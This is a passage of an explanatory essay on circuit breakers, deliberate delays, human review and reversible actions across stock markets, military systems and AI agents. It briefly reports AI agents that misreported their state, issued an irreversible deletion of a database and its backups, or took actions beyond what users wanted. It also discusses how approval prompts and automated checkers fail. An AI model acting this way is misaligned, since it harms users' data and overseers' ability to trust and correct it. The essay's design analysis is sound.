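On the morning of 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy sent US shares sharply lower and set off 1,278 single-stock halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an estimate that about 85% of the day's halts were in exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares but trade like a single share. A fund's fair price depends on the shares it owns, but nearly half of those had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange because other safeguards had delayed their opening.

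Traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices plunged until they triggered the halts. One safeguard had removed information that might have kept another from triggering. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the halts affected only a few hundred products, so many of them must have been halted more than once. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) says that exchanges made things worse by responding at different times and in different ways.

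China introduced market-wide trading halts at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of the opening. The authorities withdrew the scheme after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts had failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information.

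The gap between China's two limits was probably too small. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, another drop of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone thinking of selling had good reason to sell immediately. In the US, the first halt comes at 7% and the market closes at 20%.

The US market-wide rule faced its hardest test in March 2020, when the pandemic set off four halts in eight trading days.

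| Date | Time of the 7% fall | After trading resumed | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | Recovered a little, then fell | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | Reopened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | Fell further, then recovered | 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the system had "worked as intended". Trading did stop each time the index fell 7% and restart after 15 minutes, but that is little evidence that the halts helped. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that triggered the halt. On 16 March it reached the limit one second after the opening, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions. In an MIT Sloan article, MIT finance researcher Hui Chen questioned whether such frequent pauses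 were necessary during a major fundamental shock. A 15-minute halt could not change the bad news. At best, it gave people time to react more calmly, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without it.

The most recent test was in South Korea, where the exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when an index falls 8% or 15%, then holds a ten-minute auction, and closes for the day at 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 6 November 2026, the exchange halted trading in its main index, the KOSPI, three minutes after opening. This was its tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

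Korea also has a milder safeguard, the "sidecar". When KOSPI futures move 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange blocks orders from trading programs in that direction for five minutes, while other investors can keep trading. By late September, the KOSPI had set off 49 sidecars in 2026, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008, and the smaller Kosdaq index had set off another 32. Im (2026) points out in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that a brief imbalance caused by one large trade can set off a sidecar just as a real threat to the market can.

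On 28 and 29 July, sidecars failed to stop the fall, and the exchange had to halt the whole market. Critics quoted in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) said that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterwards. The economist Shin Se-don said the safeguard was not at fault and a correction was inevitable because prices had risen too far. If Shin is right, the sidecars could not have prevented the fall, but their frequent use still suggests that the threshold for triggering them is too low for such a volatile market. The US dropped its own version in 1999.

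### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also cause some of the selling that a halt is supposed to stop. Suppose the market is close to its limit, and an investor who may need cash this afternoon sees a 20% chance of a halt that would cost $500, perhaps because a bill would go unpaid. Waiting has an expected cost of $100, so it makes sense to sell now unless the investor expects to gain more than that from a recovery in prices. If other investors reason the same way and their sales raise the chance of a halt to 40%, the expected cost doubles to $200, and more people sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, because the limit seems to pull the price towards it.

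Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, used a mathematical model to compare how a market behaved with and without a halt. As the price neared the limit, it swung more widely, trading increased and a halt became more likely. Their analysis of market data supported these predictions. In the model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, because it prevents some useful trades as well as some foolish ones.

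*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that reached their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings on share prices was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt.

Other studies found no such pull. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) says researchers have reached no consensus. It cites one study that found a magnet effect in Korean shares and another, by Arak and Cook, that found the opposite in US Treasury bond futures, where prices tended to turn back near the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also reports that limits calmed trading.

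Studies may disagree partly because they examine different rules. A limit on one share still leaves a trader free to raise cash by selling something else, while a market-wide halt does not. The magnet effect is also hard to distinguish from ordinary momentum, because a price near its limit is usually already falling fast. Market-wide halts are rare, so researchers have few cases to compare. The evidence is strong enough to treat the magnet effect as a real risk for market-wide halts, but not to assume that every limit produces it.

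*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found in theory that the effect is weaker when a halt depends on how much prices are swinging rather than on the price level, so designers could reduce it by changing the trigger. In Hong Kong, if the price of a major stock moves too far in five minutes, trading continues within a fixed price band for the next five instead of stopping, so nobody is completely locked in.

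How well a circuit breaker works also depends on what caused prices to fall. In a computer simulation, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that price limits and trading halts were about equally good at preventing a fall caused by mistaken orders, but it warns that results might differ for other causes. A halt gives people time to find and cancel a mistaken order, but it is less useful when investors have correctly concluded that shares are worth less.

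### What a halt needs

A halt needs a signal that the error itself does not corrupt, a safe stopped state, and a world that waits.

Exchanges have a fairly good signal for when to halt trading, because runaway selling shows up in prices. Even so, the reviewers of the March 2020 halts recommended a backup in case the S&P 500 index became unavailable. In other systems, failures can be harder to see. Knight's old software had lost the counter that should have stopped it, and the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In Minab, a rule that blocked strikes based on old records would have failed if it had judged a record's age by its last review, because staff had repeatedly approved the school's entry without correcting it. The rule would have needed the date of the newest image or other evidence that somebody had actually checked.

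Stopping a system is safe only if the system is safe once stopped. When a market closes, investors keep the shares they already own. If Knight had disconnected its router, its position would have stopped growing, but it would still have had unwanted shares to sell. A car at 45 mph needs working brakes and steering to stop, and a stationary car on a freeway is a danger. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some duplicated and others missing. Programmers can avoid this by grouping the changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

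A halt also works only if events outside the system can wait until it ends. An exchange can stop trading in its own market because it controls everybody's access. A single trading firm can't, and in 2010 prices kept falling while individual firms paused. An incoming missile keeps coming when the defending battery stops, so a halt that protects friendly aircraft may leave a city undefended. The school in Minab, however, would still have been there a week later. Halts are therefore much better suited to choosing fixed targets than to missile defence.

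### Halts for weapons

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose circuit breakers for military AI. They worry that opposing systems could react to each other faster than commanders can follow, much as trading programs reacted to each other in the 2010 flash crash. They also think commanders with only minutes to respond would tend to accept whatever the software recommends.

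One proposed measure of escalation could combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every country to build a limit based on this measure into its autonomous weapons and decision software. If fighting escalated too quickly, the software would pause or reduce offensive action on all sides, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

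The paper acknowledges that no central body controls a battlefield as an exchange controls a market, and that an aggressor might reach its goals without crossing the limit. In response, it proposes including subtler forms of aggression in the measure and letting defenders respond in proportion. It argues that this is better than letting a skirmish become a war, even if the defenders lose some ground.

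That may be right for a border clash between nuclear powers that both want to avoid a war. It is much less convincing for a country under invasion. The attacker's own troops could push the measure over the limit, and the software would then have to determine which side counts as the defender, which is often what the war is about. There could also be a magnet effect, since an army that expects a pause has a reason to strike before the pause starts.

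Enforcement would also be difficult. Brown and colleagues point to the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors can find and count chemical stockpiles, but a government could remove a software limit shortly after an inspection. The proposal has no test results yet, and Brown and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon try it in simulations first.

A country could limit its own systems without waiting for a treaty. For instance, it could cap the number of fixed targets on a day's strike list at the number analysts had checked against an independent source. If 20 analysts each checked 16 sites a day, the list could grow by 320. A shortage of analysts would then lead to fewer strikes, whereas in Iran the pace of strikes left less time for checking. The military would have to accept a slower campaign, and would probably want an exception for mobile launchers, which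 could escape while analysts checked them.

### Limits on agents

The equivalent safeguards for AI agents are simpler to build, because a company controls the accounts and tools its agents use. A *spending limit* caps an agent's total spending, a *rate limit* caps how often it can act, and an automatic stop ends a run that crosses a limit. These safeguards should be in the payment system or the harness, outside the language model, so that an agent can't exceed a limit by misreading an instruction or losing count.

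Suppose a purchasing agent with a faulty price list places a useless $40 order every six seconds, wasting $24,000 an hour. A spending limit of $1,000 a day would stop it after two and a half minutes. A rate limit of one order a minute would only slow it, reducing the loss to $2,400 in the first hour and giving somebody more time to notice. If 50 agents share the same faulty list, they can lose $50,000 a day while each stays within its own spending limit. The company therefore also needs an overall limit, just as the US has trading halts for both single stocks and the whole market.

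A company's limits can't prevent a feedback loop between companies, though. Peter Atanasoff, a marketing executive and former consultant interviewed by IT Brew, imagines retailers' agents reacting to news of tariffs by ordering a year's stock from China. Each order might be within its company's limit, but together they would push up prices, and these markets have no circuit breakers. An exchange's operator can halt all trading, but nobody can do the same for buyers who deal with thousands of separate suppliers, unless they all use one online marketplace whose operator is willing to step in.

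An automatic stop can also end runs that are no longer making progress. This might have applied to 40% of the failures Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. Stopping a stuck agent saves money but doesn't finish its task. It would be safer to restart the agent from the original instructions and facts that someone has verified, or hand the task to a person, than to let the agent resume with its old mistakes still in the context.

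If the limits are so low that an agent stops several times a day for harmless reasons, its users will probably raise them or approve every request without reading it. One remedy, modeled on the 15-second countdown for stocks, is to hold the unusual action while software checks it and call a person only if the problem remains.

Limits on totals and rates help stop failures that build up over many actions, but they offer little protection against a single very harmful one. PocketOS lost its database and backups to one deletion request, which any reasonable limit on requests per minute would have allowed. To prevent a first mistake that large, a company has to deny the agent permission for such actions or delay them long enough for someone to cancel them.

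## Deliberate delay

A *deliberate delay* is a wait built into a process so that it can't act at full speed. Unlike a circuit breaker, which acts only when something has crossed a limit, a delay applies even when nothing looks wrong. Designers use delays to remove the reward for being fastest, to let more data arrive, or to give a person time to judge. These purposes call for waits ranging from a third of a millisecond to several days, and a delay that serves one purpose may do nothing for the others.

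### Removing the reward for speed

Suppose a share costs $10.00 on two exchanges, and news lifts its price on one of them to $10.05. For a fraction of a second, a market maker's old offer to sell at $10.00 remains on the other. Traders race to buy there and sell at the new price, and the one with the quickest connection wins. This is called *latency arbitrage*. It costs investors more than $5 billion a year, according to a US court opinion reprinted in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026). *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimates that about the same sum is at stake in stock markets worldwide. The average race was worth only half the smallest possible price step, but there were a great many of them. The paper also estimates that market designs that eliminated these races would cut the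 cost of liquidity by 17%.

The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. During the delay, its software checks for signs that prices on different exchanges no longer match and updates traders' prices on IEX, often before the arbitrageur's order arrives. The SEC (2016) approved IEX as a national exchange, and in 2025 it approved an options exchange with the same delay. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the second approval in court and lost in May 2026. Global Trading's *IEX* reports that the SEC had found that investors "do not typically trade in microseconds", so the delay should not harm most of them.

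*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) makes a more radical proposal. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news. One of them has an outdated offer on the exchange and rushes to change it, while the other nine rush to accept it. The first message to arrive wins, so the firm with the offer loses nine times out of ten, or (N − 1)/N of the time with N firms. Market makers pass on this cost, called *adverse selection*, by giving everyone worse prices.

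Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than the market maker benefits only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in 1,000. If several traders want the same outdated offer, they must compete on price instead of speed.

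Tests of small delays have been fairly encouraging. When IEX became an exchange, it introduced stocks in alphabetical order, which allowed a comparison between stocks with and without the delay. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* found that trading costs and adverse selection fell, although the results on how well prices reflected new information were mixed. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, found that a delay on the European derivatives exchange Eurex improved liquidity. But a delay may help one exchange partly by hurting others, for example by driving the most harmful orders to them, so these results don't settle whether the whole market benefits.

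Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batch auctions every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the change by comparing 100 large Taiwanese stocks with Korean ones. Adverse selection rose after the switch, as Budish and colleagues' theory predicts. Trading costs increased in heavily traded stocks, but in less active ones, other savings for market makers offset the rise. Price efficiency improved on some measures and worsened on others.

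Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the same switch. Using Hong Kong's exchange for comparison, it found that continuous trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices more stable. Citadel Securities profits from fast trading, and Korea is probably a better comparison because its pandemic response resembled Taiwan's. But both studies depend on a single change made just as the pandemic hit markets, and auction data and continuous data record trading costs differently.

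These delays don't give anyone time to catch a mistake. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light, roughly 700 times as long as IEX's 350-microsecond delay. A fixed delay also doesn't reduce the number of orders. Knight Capital would have made the same 4 million trades if all its orders had arrived 350 microseconds later.

Batch auctions might help indirectly. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in a letter to the US futures regulator that the auctions would encourage traders to leave more orders waiting in the market, which should make small flash crashes less likely. But with ten auctions a second, a contract could still change hands 600 times a minute, so auctions alone would not have stopped the feedback loop of May 2010.

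### How long to wait for more data

A delay meant to let data arrive should continue as long as waiting longer is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. If waiting another hour lowers the chance of a wrong action by d, a wrong action does harm L, and the extra hour of delay does harm c, then the wait is worthwhile when d × L is greater than c.

For example, a company's software flags a customer record for removal because it looks like a duplicate. The chance that removing it is a mistake starts at 4% and halves every hour as new orders and messages come in. Each hour of delay costs $5. A mistake costs $100 to put right if the software archives the record, but costs $20,000 if it deletes the record permanently.

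| Hour of waiting | Chance of a mistake afterwards | Value of that hour when archiving | Value of that hour when deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $2.00 | $400 |
| 2 | 1% | $1.00 | $200 |
| 3 | 0.5% | $0.50 | $100 |
| 7 | 0.03% | $0.03 | $6.25 |
| 8 | 0.02% | $0.02 | $3.13 |

The software should archive at once, because even the first hour of delay would save less than the $5 it costs. It should wait seven hours before deleting, which lowers the expected cost of a deletion from $800 to about $41, including $35 for the delay.

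The hour-by-hour version of the rule works only if evidence arrives steadily. If the customer will answer an email in three hours and no other evidence will arrive sooner, the company has to compare the value of the answer with the cost of waiting all three hours. The rule also requires an accurate error rate. If the software estimated its chance of a mistake at 0.01% instead of 4%, it would calculate an expected saving of at most $2 from waiting, so it would delete the record immediately.

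Waiting is pointless if no new information will come. A week's delay in Minab would have saved the school only if someone had used the week to check the record. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado would probably have had better data soon, but if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. Waiting can also quickly become more dangerous, as it did during the one-second wait in Uber's software.

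### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

A delay meant for human judgement helps only if someone uses it to check what the system is doing. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* describes two booksellers whose programs set their prices from each other's. One charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and in April 2011 a textbook on the genetics of flies passed $23.6 million on Amazon. From a starting price of $40, that takes 56 rounds, which would last less than a minute at one round a second and eight weeks at one a day. Even at the slower pace, the price would get just as high if neither seller checked it.

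Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of a person who did stop to think. Early on 26 September 1983, he was in command at a bunker near Moscow that checked alerts from new early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability "highest". Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says the alerts went to the General Staff automatically, but Petrov had to judge whether the attack was real.

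The first error was probably a reflection. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) explains that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun had lined up. High clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like the hot gas from a missile. Different clouds then produced the other reports. The five reported launches were therefore dependent errors, and the later ones did not confirm the first.

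Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, not five missiles, and he knew the system had flaws. He told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the alert also seemed too clear. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he wasn't sure that was possible. Operators watching for missiles by other means had detected none.

That last reason was weaker than it sounds. Forden and colleagues say satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and ground radars about 15, because the radars couldn't detect warheads until they rose above the horizon. Petrov reached his decision less than five minutes after the alert began, according to a note published with their article, though Russia Matters says he had ten minutes. Either way, even in a real attack, the radars would probably have shown nothing by then. Waiting another ten minutes would have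 brought much better evidence but used up much of the leadership's time to respond.

No rule limited how long Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during a 1983 missile alert, could think before reporting it. He called headquarters and reported a malfunction, then waited 23 minutes before he was sure that no missiles were coming. He later said the odds that the alert was real had been 50-50.

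Petrov's judgement was good, but one good outcome proves little about human review. A coin toss would have been right half the time, and the argument about five missiles would have been wrong if the United States had begun with a small strike. Retellings also tend to exaggerate how much depended on him. At least three more command centres would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces were organised to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not on a satellite warning alone. A mistake by Petrov would have increased the danger, but it probably would not have started a war by itself.

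Forden and colleagues think the Soviet Union added a more dependable safeguard the following year by using another satellite to view the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that the sun could not dazzle both satellites at once.

### Approval prompts for agents

People who supervise AI agents face a stream of routine requests rather than one extraordinary alarm like Petrov's. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

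A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professional testers on coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that approval becomes routine with repetition. Automation bias may also contribute.

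Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. If their errors had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but people and software seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands. Adding the testers' review to the checker's would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

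These figures come from Anthropic and support a product it sells. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the checker missed 17%. Anthropic acknowledged that replacing careful manual approval with the checker is arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment is good evidence against relying on frequent prompts, but weaker evidence about an engineer who reviews one important change.

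When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for requests to run a command or change a file. Some of those rejections must reflect the user's taste more than an error in the plan, but people are evidently willing to object when a decision looks worth their attention. Too many small requests can also lead users to turn off the check altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

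It would therefore make sense to ask people rarely and have them spend longer on each answer. Suppose a team's agents make 1,000 requests a day. Reviewing them all at 15 seconds each takes just over four hours. If software handled the routine requests and people reviewed only the ten for irreversible actions, they could spend 25 minutes on each in the same time.

### Making actions reversible

Delay prevents some mistakes, and making actions reversible lowers the cost of those that remain. In the customer-record example, archiving immediately has an expected cost of $4, compared with $41 for deleting after the best possible wait. A company can also combine the two, as Railway did when it began delaying deletions.

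*Staged release* means giving a new system a small part of the work first. IEX planned to open its options exchange this way, adding securities in six groups between 2 and 30 October 2026, according to IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays*. Knight lost $460 million across 154 stocks. If those losses were spread evenly, limiting its new order type to one stock on the first morning would have reduced them to about $3 million. But a staged release reveals only faults that appear in the first group, and only if someone checks the results before adding the next.

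Backups limit the loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. They have to be stored where the action they protect against can't affect them, as PocketOS discovered. They help less with an error that goes unnoticed for months, because every recent copy will contain it.

An agent's mistake can remain both in the files and in the agent's own record of its work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves both each time the agent makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point to return to and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the files and the record from that point and adds the note.

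They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. After each attempt, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed to meet. With GPT-5.4, an agent that could go back had a success rate of 87.8%, compared with 62.2% for one that carried on. The researchers also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one both ways. Of these, 30% succeeded after going back, compared with 8% after carrying on.

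One task shows why partial reversal can work better than either carrying on or starting again. The agent had to repair a software library while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged, but it used a wrong setting and overwrote them. An agent that carried on made new damaged files that did not match the originals. Another restarted 26 times, losing its finished repairs each time, and never met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the overwriting, kept its repairs and completed the task.

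Every part of the system mattered. Without the note, success fell to 51.2%, probably because agents repeated mistakes they no longer remembered. This fits Wang, Wen and colleagues' finding that going back would not have been enough in most of the failed runs they studied. When the system restored the agent's record but not its files, the two no longer matched, and success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for simply carrying on.

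AgentRewind can restore only files in the agent's workspace. It can't recall an email, cancel a share purchase or recover a database that another company has deleted. It also depended on outside tests to alert the agent to errors, so it offers little protection against errors that nobody detects. Actions that reach outside the workspace still need a delay or a permission limit.

### Rivals that do not wait

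The strongest objection to deliberate delay is that anyone who waits may lose to a rival who doesn't. Defense One describes a hypothetical in which two countries' cyber defences automatically strike back at an attacker's networks. One intrusion sets off a response, which sets off another. Even if people on one side notice the loop and want to stop, stopping alone would leave their country vulnerable, though both countries would be better off if they stopped together.

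A shared rule can solve this problem by making everyone wait. IEX's delay doesn't put one of its traders behind another, because every incoming order goes through the coil. A slower exchange could still lose business to faster ones, but when the SEC approved IEX in 2016, it required other trading centres to honour automated prices even if a small delay made them slower to reach.

Exchanges seldom adopt such rules on their own, even when the rules would help. In Taiwan, trading volume rose after the exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading, and exchanges earn more when volume rises. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why most exchanges have kept continuous trading despite its costs to investors. In 2021 only one US exchange operator had permission to run batch auctions, on one of its smaller exchanges, and it planned to keep continuous trading alongside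 them. A regulator could require all exchanges to switch to batch auctions at the same time.

Countries have no such regulator, and a delay in military software is much harder to inspect than a coil of cable. They can still make waiting less dangerous for themselves. The Soviet Union planned to retaliate with the missiles and submarines that survived an attack, so its leaders did not have to act on the first warning. A country whose forces would be destroyed in the first strike has much less time to find out whether an alarm is false.
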